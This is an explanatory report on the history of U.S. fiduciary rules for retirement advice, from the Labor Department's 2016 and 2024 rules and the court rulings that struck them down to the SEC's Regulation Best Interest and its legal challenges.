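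- **Jackson National.** Its president wrote that firms would find compliance "very difficult, if not impossible". Mike Wells, who ran its British parent, told investors that the company would build whatever product suited the new rules and adapt faster than its competitors.
- **Transamerica.** It called the proposed standard "unworkable". The chief executive of its Dutch parent, Aegon, told investors that the group had a "track record of being able to adjust".
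- **Prudential Financial**, an American company unrelated to Jackson's parent. It warned the department of a "significant challenge" and higher costs, and told investors that it could adapt to "any regulatory framework that emerges".

Warren and Cummings argued that the companies' statements to investors were more credible than their statements to regulators, because securities law punishes companies for misleading shareholders but they face no penalty for exaggerating to a regulator.

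The companies answered that both sets of statements were true. Prudential said it could handle the disruption better than most competitors and still worry about American households, as InvestmentNews reported in *Sen. Warren, Rep. Cummings accuse financial industry of crying wolf* (2016). Transamerica said Aegon's chief executive had been speaking about a group operating in 25 markets. Lincoln told Insurance Journal (2016) that it could sell other products, but that they might not offer customers the flexibility and growing income of variable annuities. The American Council of Life Insurers (2016), the industry's main trade group, said insurers might have to comply with a rule that would hurt lower- and middle-income savers.

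This is a reasonable defense of the warnings about customers. An insurer can protect its profits by dropping small accounts, which would please its shareholders but not the customers it dropped. Executives also have reasons to sound confident on earnings calls, and Glass was talking about whatever rule finally emerged, which Lincoln was still trying to change. The defense is weaker for the claims that firms could not comply at all, because a company that expects to adapt to any framework does not believe that the framework is impossible to follow.

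### How the 2016 rule worked

The Department of Labor published its final rule on April 8, 2016. *Definition of the Term "Fiduciary"* (2016) covered anyone who received pay in connection with an investment recommendation and directed it at a specific person. A recommendation was anything a reasonable listener would take as a suggestion to act or refrain from acting, whether a person or a computer program initiated it. The rule excluded general newsletters, investor education, and advice to independent professionals who could protect their own interests.

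The department had dropped two conditions of the 1975 test, that advice be given "on a regular basis" and that it serve as "a primary basis" for decisions. A salesperson who met a saver once and recommended moving $200,000 into an IRA had no fiduciary duty under the old test. The new rule imposed one, which made the salesperson's commission a prohibited transaction.

The Best Interest Contract Exemption then allowed the commission again if the firm met certain conditions. The firm had to acknowledge that it was a fiduciary, give prudent advice in the customer's best interest, take no more than reasonable compensation and make no misleading statements. It had to disclose its conflicts of interest and could not use quotas, bonuses or contests that pushed staff toward bad recommendations. For an IRA, it had to put its promises of fair conduct in a contract that the customer could enforce.

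ERISA gave IRA owners no federal right to sue, so the contract let them sue for breach of contract instead. Members of workplace plans didn't need one because they could already sue under ERISA. The firm could not make customers waive their right to join a class action, in which many people with similar claims sue together. An overpriced fund may cost one saver a couple of thousand dollars a year, which is too little to justify a lawsuit, but the combined claims of ten thousand savers would attract lawyers. Jones quoted the department as calling enforceability and potential liability "central goals of this regulatory project".

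Sellers of fixed-rate annuities could use a simpler exemption, but those who took commissions on variable or indexed annuities had to use the contract. The department considered variable and indexed annuities complex and prone to conflicts.

### What changed in the text, and why

The exemption resulted partly from the first round of lobbying. In 2011 the industry complained about losing commissions, and the department promised exemptions to preserve them. The department kept that promise in its 2015 proposal, but made the exemption conditional on the contract.

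The second round brought many smaller changes. In April 2016 the Department of Labor (2016) published a chart listing criticisms of the 2015 proposal and its responses. The department dropped the contract requirement for workplace plans, let firms include the IRA contract in account-opening papers, and no longer required each adviser to sign. Existing customers could accept the new terms by not objecting. The department removed requirements to project costs over one, five and ten years and to make annual disclosures, along with most of the planned data collection. It also deleted a list that would have limited which assets the exemption covered. It confirmed that firms could sell their own products, protected payments on investments customers already held, and dropped the idea of an easier exemption for low-fee products.

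The department kept the rule's main provisions. One-time rollover advice still created a fiduciary duty, the rule still covered IRAs, and customers could still bring class actions. The changes made the rule cheaper to follow but kept the liability that firms feared most.

The chart is fairly good evidence that comments produced these changes, since the department matched each change to a complaint. It is weaker evidence of who had the power, because agencies must consider comments and have reason to advertise that they listened, and some may propose more than they expect to keep.

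*Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues, 2024) studied 264,709 comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act. The Labor Department's rule was not among them, so the study offers only limited evidence about this fight. Agencies were more likely to incorporate text from wealthier organizations' comments into the preambles that explain final rules. Organizations with more members did no better. Much of the wealthy groups' advantage came from legal and technical skill, and little of it from campaign donations or total spending on lobbyists. However, a preamble is not binding law, and an agency can repeat a comment there in order to reject it.

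Other studies have had mixed findings. Libgober (2020) compared what commenters on financial rules requested with the text of the rules, and found that concessions were widespread and correlated with market outcomes. But Carpenter and colleagues also cite a study of thousands of comments to the SEC in which an organization's resources did not predict whether it won changes.

The Labor Department's concessions fit the explanation based on expertise. Firms won changes on signatures, call centers and cost projections, where they knew how the business ran and could show that a requirement would not work. Form letters and boxes of petitions don't provide that kind of information, though they may impress politicians.

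Campaign money is harder to interpret. POGO reported that Wagner had received more than $700,000 from investment and insurance firms since 2011, and work cited by Carpenter and colleagues found that legislators who receive more corporate money lobby agencies for those companies more often. But several large investment firms are based in Missouri, so Wagner would have had constituents to defend even without donations. Companies also tend to give to politicians who already agree with them.

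### The veto, the memorandum and the value of delay

After the rule was final, opponents turned to Congress and the courts. Congress passed a resolution to overturn the rule in 2016, but Obama vetoed it in June, as Insurance Journal (2016) reported. Opponents lacked the votes to override the veto. Many Democrats who had asked for a softer rule evidently did not want to eliminate it. SIFMA, the Investment Company Institute and the life insurers' council spent about $8 million on lobbying in the first half of 2016, a total that covers all issues, including this rule. Business groups had meanwhile filed the lawsuits that would end the rule in 2018.

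The November 2016 election helped the rule's opponents more than their lobbying of Congress had. On February 3, 2017, President Donald Trump ordered the department to examine whether the rule would reduce access to advice, disrupt the industry in ways that hurt savers or increase litigation. If the department found any of these effects, it was to propose rescinding or revising the rule. In April it postponed the rule's start from April 10 to June 9, and the Consumer Federation of America (2017) complained that the review had disrupted firms' "remarkable progress" toward compliance.

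By then the industry was less united. Some companies had already paid to adapt, and International Business Times noted that Envestnet, which sold services to help advisers comply, supported the rule. Warren gathered replies from 21 financial firms and cited them as evidence of industry support (*Warren Letter Highlights Financial Firms' Support For Fiduciary Rule*, 2017). The Chamber of Commerce still opposed the rule, and told the department in April that the department's economic analyses were "fundamentally flawed" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2017).

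The new labor secretary, Alexander Acosta, found "no principled legal basis" for delaying the start date again, so the wider definition and the basic standards of conduct took effect on June 9, 2017. But the department said it would not pursue firms trying in good faith to comply, and it later postponed the remaining conditions, including the contract, from January 1, 2018 to July 1, 2019. The Fifth Circuit vacated the whole rule before then, so the contract requirement never took effect.

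Delay thus helped the industry more than any single change of wording. If the department had published its second proposal in early 2012, as it had promised, and then moved as fast as it did after 2015, the rule would have been final in early 2013 and in force a year later. The contract requirement would have followed by the end of 2014. Courts could still have struck the rule down, but firms would have been operating under it for some time, and the administration that wrote it would have been defending it.

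A much shorter delay, of four months, also mattered. The 2015 proposal gave firms eight months to prepare. Critics called this far too short, and the department extended the deadline for the first phase to a year. Eight months from the final rule's publication would have ended in December 2016, while Obama was still in office, but the extra four months moved the start date past Trump's inauguration. The critics' request was reasonable for a rule of this size. It became the most valuable concession they obtained partly by luck, since they could not have known in 2015 who would win the election.

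## Why did the courts strike the fiduciary rule down?

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, vacated the 2016 rule by two votes to one on March 15, 2018. The majority held that the Labor Department had defined "fiduciary" more broadly than Congress meant in 1974. Six years later, two Texas trial judges relied on that decision to block the 2024 rule. They vacated it in March 2026, after a new administration stopped defending it.

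### What "fiduciary" meant in 1974

Three sets of business groups had sued in Dallas, led by the Chamber of Commerce, the life insurers' council and a council of companies that issue indexed annuities. Barbara Lynn, the chief trial judge there, heard the cases together and rejected all of their arguments in February 2017. On appeal, Jones wrote the majority opinion, Judge Edith Brown Clement joined it, and Chief Judge Carl Stewart dissented.

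Under ERISA, a fiduciary is anyone who manages a plan, administers one, or gives it investment advice "for a fee or other compensation, direct or indirect". The case concerned the last group. Jones first presumed that when Congress uses a term courts have long used, it intends the established meaning. Under the common law, which judges have built up case by case, a fiduciary relationship is one of special trust and confidence.

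The drafting of the statute seemed to support this. Of the 42 definitions in the relevant section, 41 begin with "the term" and give its meaning. The passage on fiduciaries instead lists things a person might do to become one. Jones inferred that Congress thought the word needed no explanation. The department agreed that trust and confidence were central to the common-law meaning, but argued that ERISA had gone further. Jones answered that the department had also conceded that the statute's wording could fit the common-law meaning, so nothing required a court to depart from that meaning.

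On this view, the 1975 test was right to require regular advice, because regular advice is evidence of such a relationship. The 2016 rule did not require any relationship. Jones illustrated this with an example from the Chamber of Commerce, in which a broker tells an IRA owner, "You'll love the return on X stock", the owner buys it, and the broker collects a commission. The department accepted that this one sale would make the broker a fiduciary.

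### Selling and advising

Jones also relied on the word "for" in "advice for a fee", reading it to mean that a commission pays for the sale, while an investment adviser's fee pays for the advice. Jones found the same distinction in the Advisers Act's exclusion for brokers and in SEC decisions from 1948 onward, which treated brokers as fiduciaries only if they had put themselves in a position of trust. Other appeals courts had made this distinction too. In 1989 the Seventh Circuit refused to hold a brokerage liable for a retirement plan's losses because the plan's trustees had agreed only to listen to its sales pitch.

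This reasoning is stronger on the relationship between broker and client than on how the broker is paid. The department's 1975 explanation of its test, which Jones quoted, let a brokerage commission count as pay for advice if the broker met the other conditions, so the form of payment cannot settle whether someone is selling or advising. The distinction then depends on whether the client has come to rely on the broker over time, but a saver who hands over $200,000 after one meeting may rely on the broker just as heavily.

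Jones allowed in a footnote that an agency with the proper authority could still regulate such sales if brokers held themselves out as advisers to win a customer's trust. The department later based its 2024 rule on the customer's reasonable expectation of trust.

### Why the rule failed even under Chevron

From 1984 to 2024, courts reviewed an agency's reading of a statute in two steps, which the Supreme Court set out in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. A court first asked whether Congress had clearly answered the question. If it had, that answer controlled. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if the judges preferred another. Agencies usually won when a court reached the second step.

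Jones held that the statute was clear and the rule contradicted it, which was enough to decide the case. She then assumed for the sake of argument that the statute was ambiguous, and still found the rule unreasonable.

The court objected partly to the rule's breadth. The department had acknowledged that its general definition, on its own, could "sweep in some relationships" Congress had not meant to cover. Jones saw the contract exemption as an attempt to fix that problem, and cited a 2014 Supreme Court decision that an agency may not adopt an unreasonable reading of one provision and then rewrite others to soften it. The rule also seemed inconsistent. It exempted sales pitches to certain workplace plans with more than $50 million in assets, on the ground that neither side in such a deal expects impartial advice. Jones saw no basis beyond the department's word for assuming that smaller customers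 do expect it. But large plans employ people who can recognize a sales pitch, which is an obvious reason to treat smaller customers differently.

The majority was also suspicious of the timing. The department had read the statute one way for forty years before claiming that it gave the department power to reorganize a trillion-dollar market. The Supreme Court had warned agencies about claiming new powers under old statutes, and expected Congress to speak clearly before giving them decisions of great economic importance. In 2010, Congress had given the SEC power over brokers' conduct while protecting commissions, and had left most indexed annuities to the states. Jones did not believe that Congress had at the same time expected the Labor Department to impose stricter rules on retirement accounts, which make up so much of the same market.

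### Duties and lawsuits that Congress had left out

The contract exemption gave IRA owners promises of loyalty and prudence and a way to enforce them, neither of which ERISA gives them. The statute lets the department grant "conditional" exemptions, and the department considered these terms conditions. Jones replied that the power exists to relieve people of a prohibition, and that using it to impose duties Congress had withheld was "backdoor regulation".

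On whether savers could sue, the majority relied on *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), in which the Supreme Court held that only Congress can create a private right to enforce federal law. Jones reasoned that an agency cannot avoid this rule by writing the right into a contract, and cited *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011). In that case, drug companies had signed agreements with the government to cap prices for certain public hospitals and clinics. The Supreme Court would not let the clinics sue under the agreements because the agreements only repeated a statute that gave clinics no right to sue. The comparison is imperfect because the clinics had not signed the agreements, whereas a saver would have been a party to the contract with the broker.

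Jones also held that the exemption's ban on class action waivers violated the Federal Arbitration Act. By then the department had stopped defending that condition, and a Minnesota court had blocked it in November 2017.

The majority then vacated the entire package. The department had not argued that any part except the arbitration condition could be severed. The court therefore struck down the wider definition for workplace plans too, even though the objections about IRAs did not apply to them.

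### The dissent

Stewart thought the case should have been easy under *Chevron*. ERISA does not define "investment advice", and it authorizes the department to define technical terms. In ordinary English, someone who recommends buying a security gives investment advice. The statute covers advice for a fee "or other compensation, direct or indirect", which naturally includes a commission.

Stewart also argued that the majority's historical evidence supported the opposite conclusion. In 1940 Congress defined investment advisers broadly but excluded brokers. In 1974 it used similar language in ERISA but left out the exclusion. If Congress had the earlier law in mind, as Jones believed, the omission suggests that it wanted brokers covered. Stewart added that ERISA's other two categories already cover people with a continuing role in a plan, so requiring advisers to have such a role would make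 the advice category redundant. Jones answered that managing a plan, administering it and advising it are different activities, even if they sometimes overlap.

Stewart also did not think the common law settled the matter, because the Supreme Court had observed in 1993 that ERISA defines fiduciaries by what they do and so covers more people than trust law did. The rule also did not make fiduciaries of people who merely sold things, such as a broker who carried out a customer's order without recommending it.

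Stewart found the department's explanation for changing its mind reasonable. The department wrote the 1975 test before there were workplace accounts that employees manage themselves and before IRAs were common. By 2016 it expected savers to roll over trillions of dollars within five years, often based on a single piece of advice. An agency may revise its position when the market changes, provided it gives reasons.

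Congress had allowed the Labor Department to attach conditions to exemptions and had not limited what those conditions could be. Brokers who met the conditions could still earn commissions. The contract created no federal right to sue, because any claim under it would arise in state court under state contract law. Nothing in Dodd-Frank suggested that Congress meant to take retirement advice away from the department. Stewart said the Supreme Court's warnings about newly discovered powers did not apply, because the agencies in those cases had gone beyond what Congress had delegated to them, while the Labor Department had regulated retirement advisers since ERISA began.

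Stewart also pointed out that the majority misused a quotation to support its claim that the contract exemption existed to fix an overbroad rule. When the department wrote that its definition could "sweep in some relationships" Congress did not intend to cover, it was explaining why it had written exclusions into the definition itself, not describing the exemption.

Stewart's reading of the statute on who counts as a fiduciary is at least as natural as the majority's, and under *Chevron* that should have been enough to uphold the department's definition. The department had a weaker case for requiring the contract. Stewart was right that state law would govern claims under the contract, but the department had required it because Congress had given IRA owners no way to sue.

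### Other courts, and the appeal nobody filed

The department had mostly been winning until that week. In November 2016 a trial court in Washington, D.C., rejected a challenge by the National Association for Fixed Annuities, and Stewart drew heavily on that court's reasoning. Lynn upheld the rule in Dallas three months later. In Kansas, Market Synergy Group, which markets annuities, sued over the stricter treatment of indexed annuities and lost. The Tenth Circuit affirmed that ruling on March 13, 2018, two days before the Fifth Circuit vacated the rule.

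The Tenth Circuit, however, had ruled on a narrower complaint from Market Synergy, that the department had given too little notice and reasoning for its treatment of one product. Market Synergy did not ask the court to decide whether a broker who makes a single recommendation can be a fiduciary. The two appeals courts therefore never disagreed directly about the definition, which made the Supreme Court less likely to step in.

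The Fifth Circuit's decision against the rule received no further review. The Trump administration had defended most of the rule before that court in 2017, but after losing, it let the deadlines pass without asking the full court or the Supreme Court to review the decision. AARP and the states of California, New York and Oregon tried to take over the defense, but the Fifth Circuit refused to let them join the case.

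### The 2020 exemption

The 1975 test applied again, and it did not cover most rollover advice. In December 2020, in its last weeks, the first Trump administration tried to narrow that gap without changing the test. It published a new exemption for commissions and, in the accompanying explanation, reinterpreted the words "on a regular basis".

Under this reading, according to Groom Law Group (2026), the department would treat a rollover recommendation as the start of a regular relationship if the adviser expected to keep advising the saver about the new IRA. The adviser would then be a fiduciary from the first meeting. A salesperson who sold the saver an annuity and never expected to advise them again would not be a fiduciary. The Biden administration kept this interpretation and repeated it in a 2021 set of questions and answers.

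The 1975 test requires regular advice to a plan, and the law treats a saver's workplace plan and IRA as two different plans. Ten years of advice about the IRA therefore does not make the adviser a regular adviser to the workplace plan the money left. The American Securities Association, which represents smaller brokerages, won on this point in Florida in 2023. The Federation of Americans for Consumer Choice, which represents insurance agents and agencies, obtained a similar ruling in Texas. Both courts found the interpretation inconsistent with the department's own test, though the Florida court let stand separate guidance on what an adviser should consider and document before recommending a rollover. The Federation still described its case as pending in March 2026, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Judge Strikes Down DOL Fiduciary Rule* (2026).

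The department lost these cases because it had tried to get a new result from an old regulation, not because of how far ERISA reaches. Its remaining way to cover rollovers was therefore to replace the regulation.

### The 2024 rule

The Biden administration published its replacement rule on April 25, 2024. Someone who made an investment recommendation for pay became a fiduciary if they regularly made such recommendations as part of a business and a reasonable investor in the saver's position would see the recommendation as an expert judgment about the saver's own needs that the saver could trust to be in his or her best interest. The rule also covered anyone who claimed to be acting as a fiduciary.

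"Regular" now described the seller's business rather than the seller's history with one saver. A broker who recommended moving $200,000 during a first meeting would therefore usually have been a fiduciary again.

In response to the 2018 ruling, the department dropped the contract that savers could enforce, along with the ban on class action waivers. On appeal it argued that the new definition turned the Fifth Circuit's idea of trust and confidence into an objective test. It also noted that Jones had called a relationship of trust in a one-time rollover "ordinarily inconceivable", which leaves room for exceptions.

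Its opponents thought little had changed. *Brief for the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2025), filed in support of the insurers, pointed out that the department had again removed the requirement of regular advice to the same client, which the Fifth Circuit had treated as part of a relationship of trust and confidence. Firms that wanted commissions still had to accept duties of loyalty and prudence toward IRA owners and acknowledge in writing that they were fiduciaries. The Chamber expected plaintiffs' lawyers to use those acknowledgments in state court, which would bring back much of the liability the 2016 contract had created.

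The department had a stronger argument on lawsuits than in 2016 because its exemption no longer provided for them. The 2018 opinion supported the Chamber on one-time advice. The opinion's phrase "ordinarily inconceivable" allows for exceptions, but the department wanted to cover rollovers routinely.

### The end of Chevron and the Texas stays

On June 28, 2024, two months after the rule came out, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide what a statute means, and may not accept an agency's reading merely because the text is ambiguous. Congress can still delegate a decision to an agency, and courts must respect the agency's choice within the limits of that delegation. The Labor Department pointed to its power under ERISA to define "accounting, technical and trade terms". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replied that "fiduciary" is the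 foundation of the whole statute, not a technical term.

Four weeks later, two Texas judges stayed the rule, stopping it from taking effect while the cases continued. Judge Jeremy Kernodle in Tyler acted on July 25 in a case brought by the Federation of Americans for Consumer Choice. Judge Reed O'Connor in Fort Worth followed on July 26 in one brought by the life insurers' council and other trade groups. The rule had been due to start in September.

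*Loper Bright* probably made less difference than this sequence suggests. The Fifth Circuit had already held in 2018 that the statute was unambiguous, and even under *Chevron* an agency could not overcome such a holding with a new interpretation. Any trial judge in Texas would have had to apply that decision, and one of the two stay rulings described the department's arguments as an attempt "to relitigate" it. But the end of *Chevron* did weaken the department's prospects in other courts, including the Supreme Court, where Stewart's argument for deference no longer had any force.

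### How the 2024 rule ended

The Biden administration appealed both stays, but the Trump administration dropped the appeals in November 2025. On March 9, 2026, the life insurers' council and eight other trade groups asked O'Connor to vacate the rule. The department did not oppose the request, and the administration then still intended to write a replacement, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOL, Life Insurer Groups Ask Judge to Vacate Biden 401(k) Rule* (2026).

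Kernodle ruled first, on March 12. His one-page order, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Order and Final Judgment* (2026), notes that nobody opposed the motion and vacates the rule together with changes to an exemption for annuity sales. O'Connor's order of March 17, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order and Final Judgment* (2026), is similarly brief and also vacates the changes to the 2020 exemption. The Fifth Circuit never decided whether the 2024 rule was lawful, although some law firms have written that it struck the rule down.

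Neither judge gave reasons for the March orders, so the orders do not confirm that the rule exceeded the department's authority, although the American Council of Life Insurers and its allies declared afterward that the court had confirmed it. When the judges stayed the rule in 2024, they found that the challengers were likely to win, but those rulings were preliminary. Because the government withdrew, no court ever made a final ruling on the merits.

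According to Mondaq's *DOL Agrees to Texas Court Blocking ERISA Fiduciary Rule After Dropping Appeal*, the department's one objection was that the law on judicial review of agencies does not let a court cancel a rule for everyone. The department asked that any order protect only the parties who had sued. An administration with many rules of its own to defend has an interest in that argument. Both judges still vacated the rule nationwide.

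On March 18 the department announced it was removing the 2024 rule from the federal code and restoring the five-part test. In the press release, the responsible official, Daniel Aronowitz, objected that the rule had covered brokers and agents without "a relationship of trust and confidence", the phrase at the center of the 2018 opinion. The US Department of Labor (2026) also said it had "no current plans" for a new rule. Little changed for savers in practice, because the 2024 rule had never taken effect.

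In 2005 the department issued an opinion that advice to roll over is generally not fiduciary advice. It withdrew that opinion in the explanation attached to the 2020 exemption, then withdrew the explanation in 2026. Groom Law Group notes that it is unclear whether the 2005 opinion is back in effect. Groom expects no new rule under the current administration, but Proskauer (2026), another law firm, expects someone to try again eventually.

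### Law, location or politics?

The department's weak authority only partly explains the 2018 result. It explains why the enforceable contract was vulnerable and why the department kept having to reach IRA sellers through exemptions. It also fits the 2023 Florida ruling, which came from outside the Fifth Circuit, although that case concerned the department's own regulation and not the statute. But the department's legal position was open to challenge rather than hopeless. Five federal judges considered whether the 2016 definition fitted the statute (one in Washington, one in Dallas and three on the Fifth Circuit), and three of the five thought it did.

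Democratic presidents had appointed the three of those five judges who accepted the definition, and Republican presidents had appointed the two who rejected it. Five judges is a very small sample, but the split suggests that the outcome depended a good deal on who heard the case. The challengers had some control over that, because federal law lets people who sue an agency file where any one of them is based. National trade groups with offices in Washington could therefore sue in Texas by adding local members as plaintiffs. The plaintiffs in 2016 included chambers of commerce from Lubbock, Irving and the Houston suburb of Humble, as well as insurance agents' associations from Amarillo and Wichita Falls. In 2024 the Fort Worth chapter of the same agents' association joined the life insurers' suit.

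The challengers lost in Texas before Lynn, but suing there sent their appeal to the Fifth Circuit, where two of the three judges on the panel agreed with them. By 2024 Texas was a much safer choice, because any trial judge there had to follow the panel's 2018 decision, whereas a judge in Washington or Kansas could have disagreed with it.

The change of government explains why the government did not seek further review in 2018, why it abandoned its appeals in 2025, and why the vacatur orders contain no reasoning. It cannot explain the defeats themselves. The government was still defending the 2016 rule when the Fifth Circuit rejected it, and the Biden administration was defending the 2024 rule when the Texas judges stayed it. The first Trump administration even tried to bring some rollover advice under the fiduciary standard in 2020.

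The statute was ambiguous enough to give challengers a serious argument, the choice of court turned that argument into binding precedent, and the elections of 2016 and 2024 removed the officials who might have fought to overturn it. Of the three, the choice of court probably mattered most in 2018. The department had successfully defended its definition in Washington and Dallas, but a single loss could end the rule because a court could vacate it for the whole country.

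## How did best interest become the standard instead?

In June 2019 the SEC adopted Regulation Best Interest, which raised brokers' duties above the suitability standard, still allowed commissions and gave customers no new right to sue. Trade groups that had fought the Labor Department supported the rule and helped defend it in court. State insurance commissioners then used the phrase "best interest" in their own rule for annuities. Massachusetts went further and made brokers fiduciaries.

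### Why the industry turned to the SEC

The Fifth Circuit vacated the Labor Department's rule on March 15, 2018. That day, five of the trade groups that had sued said in a joint statement that they had long supported a best interest standard (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2018). They called on the SEC to write a "clear, consistent, and workable" one that would preserve investors' choices. The SEC proposed its rule 34 days later. A proposal of that size takes months to write, so the groups were almost certainly endorsing work already under way.

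The same groups had explained what they wanted more clearly in February 2017, when they appealed their Texas defeat. They asked for a standard from "the appropriate regulatory authority" that would cover all of a person's investment accounts, not just retirement accounts, and objected that the Labor Department's contract would expose advisers to "meritless class action lawsuits". The SEC could satisfy them on both points because its powers cover a broker's securities recommendations in any kind of account, and it can punish brokers itself without relying on customers to sue. Section 913 of the Dodd-Frank Act had also provided that a commission was not in itself a breach.

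An SEC rule could also discourage other regulators from writing stricter ones. According to the Congressional Research Service, a Labor Department official said in June 2019 that the department's next rules would follow the SEC's "as closely as possible". Brokers' lobbyists urged New Jersey and other states to reconsider their own plans because a federal standard now existed. But the industry had to accept a stricter standard than suitability.

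### The four obligations

To satisfy the rule's general obligation to act in the customer's best interest when making a recommendation, a broker must meet all four of the rule's narrower obligations.

The **disclosure obligation** requires the broker to tell the customer in writing, before or at the time of the recommendation, that it is acting as a broker, what the customer will pay and what limits apply to the products it can recommend. The broker must also disclose conflicts of interest, such as payments from fund companies. A companion rule requires a plain-English summary of the relationship, called Form CRS. The form can be at most two pages, or four for a firm that is both broker and adviser, according to *SEC Rules and Guidance for Broker-Dealers and Investment Advisers* by Forbes, Song and Rosenberg.

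Under the **care obligation**, the broker must understand the risks, rewards and costs of a recommendation and reasonably believe that it is in this customer's best interest. The broker should also consider reasonable alternatives that the firm offers. Regulators judge the recommendation by what the broker knew at the time, not by how the investment performed. The proposed rule's text did not mention cost. The final version added it, which the SEC (2019) listed as one of the improvements.

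The **conflict of interest obligation** requires the firm to have written procedures for finding its conflicts and at least disclosing or eliminating them. The firm must also reduce any incentive that could lead an individual broker to put the broker's or the firm's interest first. If it sells only a limited range of products, its procedures must prevent that limit from producing self-interested recommendations. It must eliminate sales contests, quotas and bonuses based on selling particular securities, or types of securities, within a limited period, such as a holiday for whoever sells the most of one fund in March.

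The **compliance obligation**, which the SEC added after the proposal, requires procedures for following the rule as a whole.

The care obligation closely follows the structure of suitability, but it explicitly mentions cost and extends the old ban on excessive trading to accounts the broker doesn't control. The conflict obligation is the larger change. Under suitability, a broker needed a reasonable basis for each recommendation. Now a regulator can also examine a firm's bonus plan and object to the incentive itself, without proving that any one recommendation was unsuitable.

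The conflict obligation has limits, though. The ban on contests doesn't cover a higher commission that a fund pays year-round, although the firm must disclose the difference and reduce its effect on individual brokers. The duty to reduce incentives applies to the people who make recommendations, so if a fund company pays the firm itself, disclosure may be enough unless the payment also affects the brokers' incentives or limits the products they can offer.

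### What the rule leaves out

The SEC never defined "best interest", preferring to judge each recommendation on its facts through the four obligations. A majority of its own Investor Advisory Committee had asked it to require brokers to recommend the options they reasonably believed were the best available, and to call this a fiduciary duty. Barbara Roper of the Consumer Federation of America made a similar case to a House subcommittee. Roper accepted that there would often be no single best product, but thought brokers should have to narrow down the "dozens or even hundreds" that suitability would allow. The SEC's requirement to consider reasonable alternatives pushes brokers to narrow the field, but doesn't settle how far.

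The rule does not generally require brokers to monitor an account after the sale. But if a broker agrees to monitor one, the SEC treats silence after a review as a recommendation to hold, which the rule covers.

Most commissions remain lawful. The SEC argued that commissions can cost long-term investors less than annual fees, and that some savers have too little money to meet advisers' account minimums.

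The SEC's rule also doesn't give customers a new right to sue. The SEC had said in its proposal that it did not intend to create one, and many industry commenters asked it to say so explicitly in the final rule. Customers can still bring other claims, such as fraud, but they depend on regulators to enforce this rule. The Labor Department's 2016 exemption had relied on the threat of class actions for enforcement.

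### Why the SEC rejected a fiduciary standard

The SEC considered making brokers fiduciaries by either applying the existing duty under the Advisers Act to them or writing a new standard for both brokers and advisers. It rejected the first option as a poor fit for people who give separate recommendations and earn commissions on them. It rejected the second partly because it would replace some of the law that had protected advisers' clients for decades. It argued that either option would raise costs and leave savers with fewer ways to get advice. Its main evidence was an industry survey of how firms had responded to the Labor Department's rule, which is a separate question from how much those responses hurt savers.

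The SEC also argued that a fiduciary standard would add little protection, because brokers and advisers would already owe "substantially similar" duties when they made a recommendation. That argument is hard to reconcile with its warnings about cost. If the duties were similar, most of the added expense would have to come from monitoring accounts or giving up commissions, but section 913 let the SEC adopt a fiduciary standard that required neither. The SEC's reasoning is therefore more persuasive against copying the Advisers Act in full than against adopting the standard Congress had authorized. The SEC could fairly reply that firms would spend money preparing for any new fiduciary duty, and that courts would take years to settle what it meant.

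The commissioners adopted the rule three to one. The dissenter, Robert Jackson, said the SEC should have put investors first, as Congress had expressly authorized it to do. He called the core standard "far too ambiguous" and predicted that conflicts would "continue to taint the advice American investors receive from brokers".

Democrats in Congress agreed. Thirty-five members had written to the SEC in September 2018, objecting that savers could "consent" to harmful conduct through disclosures most of them would never read. In June 2019 the House passed a spending bill with an amendment by Representative Maxine Waters that would have barred the SEC from spending money on the rule. The final spending law, which Trump signed in December, omitted the amendment.

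### The challenge from the other side

This time the plaintiffs wanted a stricter rule. XY Planning Network, an organization of investment advisers, sued with one of its members, Ford Financial Solutions. Seven states and the District of Columbia brought a separate case. They argued that Dodd-Frank allowed the SEC to change brokers' duties only by giving them the same fiduciary standard as advisers.

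The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, rejected both challenges in *XY Planning Network, LLC v. SEC* on June 26, 2020, four days before brokers had to comply. Judge Michael Park relied on the word "may". Under Section 913(f), the SEC "may" make rules on the standards of care for brokers and advisers, and under Section 913(g) it "may" adopt a uniform fiduciary standard. Park read these as separate powers and held that the SEC could use either or neither.

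The drafting history supports this reading. The House bill required the SEC to write a uniform standard, and the Senate bill required it to address any gaps it found in the existing rules. Congress kept both provisions but changed "shall" to "may" in each. Park wrote that Section 913(g) still had a purpose because it made clear that the SEC could impose a fiduciary duty on brokers despite their exclusion from the Advisers Act.

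The challengers also argued that the SEC had ignored evidence that customers could not tell brokers from advisers, even with disclosure forms. Park found that the SEC had weighed this confusion against the cost of advice and given adequate reasons for its choice. The states attacked the SEC's economic analysis, the ground on which another court had vacated its annuity rule in 2010. Park replied that the SEC had to give a reasoned explanation, but not necessarily one with numbers. He called the challengers' preference for a fiduciary standard "a policy quarrel dressed up as an APA claim", referring to the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules.

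The court first had to decide whether anyone had been harmed enough to sue. It dismissed the states' claim that conflicted advice would reduce their tax revenue as too speculative. Ford qualified because it attracted clients by advertising its fiduciary duty, and brokers could now advertise that they too acted in customers' "best interest". The court treated the similar wording as a commercial injury to advisers, although the wording did not make the rule unlawful.

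Judge Richard Sullivan agreed with Park on the law but would have dismissed Ford's claim too. He pointed out that striking down the rule would have left brokers with even fewer obligations. This seriously weakened the challengers' position. The court could cancel Regulation Best Interest, but it could not order the SEC to write a fiduciary rule because Congress had not required one.

The brokers' trade group SIFMA, the Chamber of Commerce, the life insurers' council and the Financial Services Institute filed a brief supporting the SEC. All four had sued to stop the Labor Department's 2016 rule.

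### The same words on annuities

The SEC's rule does not cover fixed and indexed annuities, which count as insurance. In February 2020 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners revised its model rule on annuity sales to require agents to act in the buyer's "best interest", without placing their own or the insurer's financial interest ahead of the buyer's. Agents must meet obligations on care, disclosure, conflicts of interest and documentation. Like the SEC's rule, the model rule bans time-limited contests for selling particular products.

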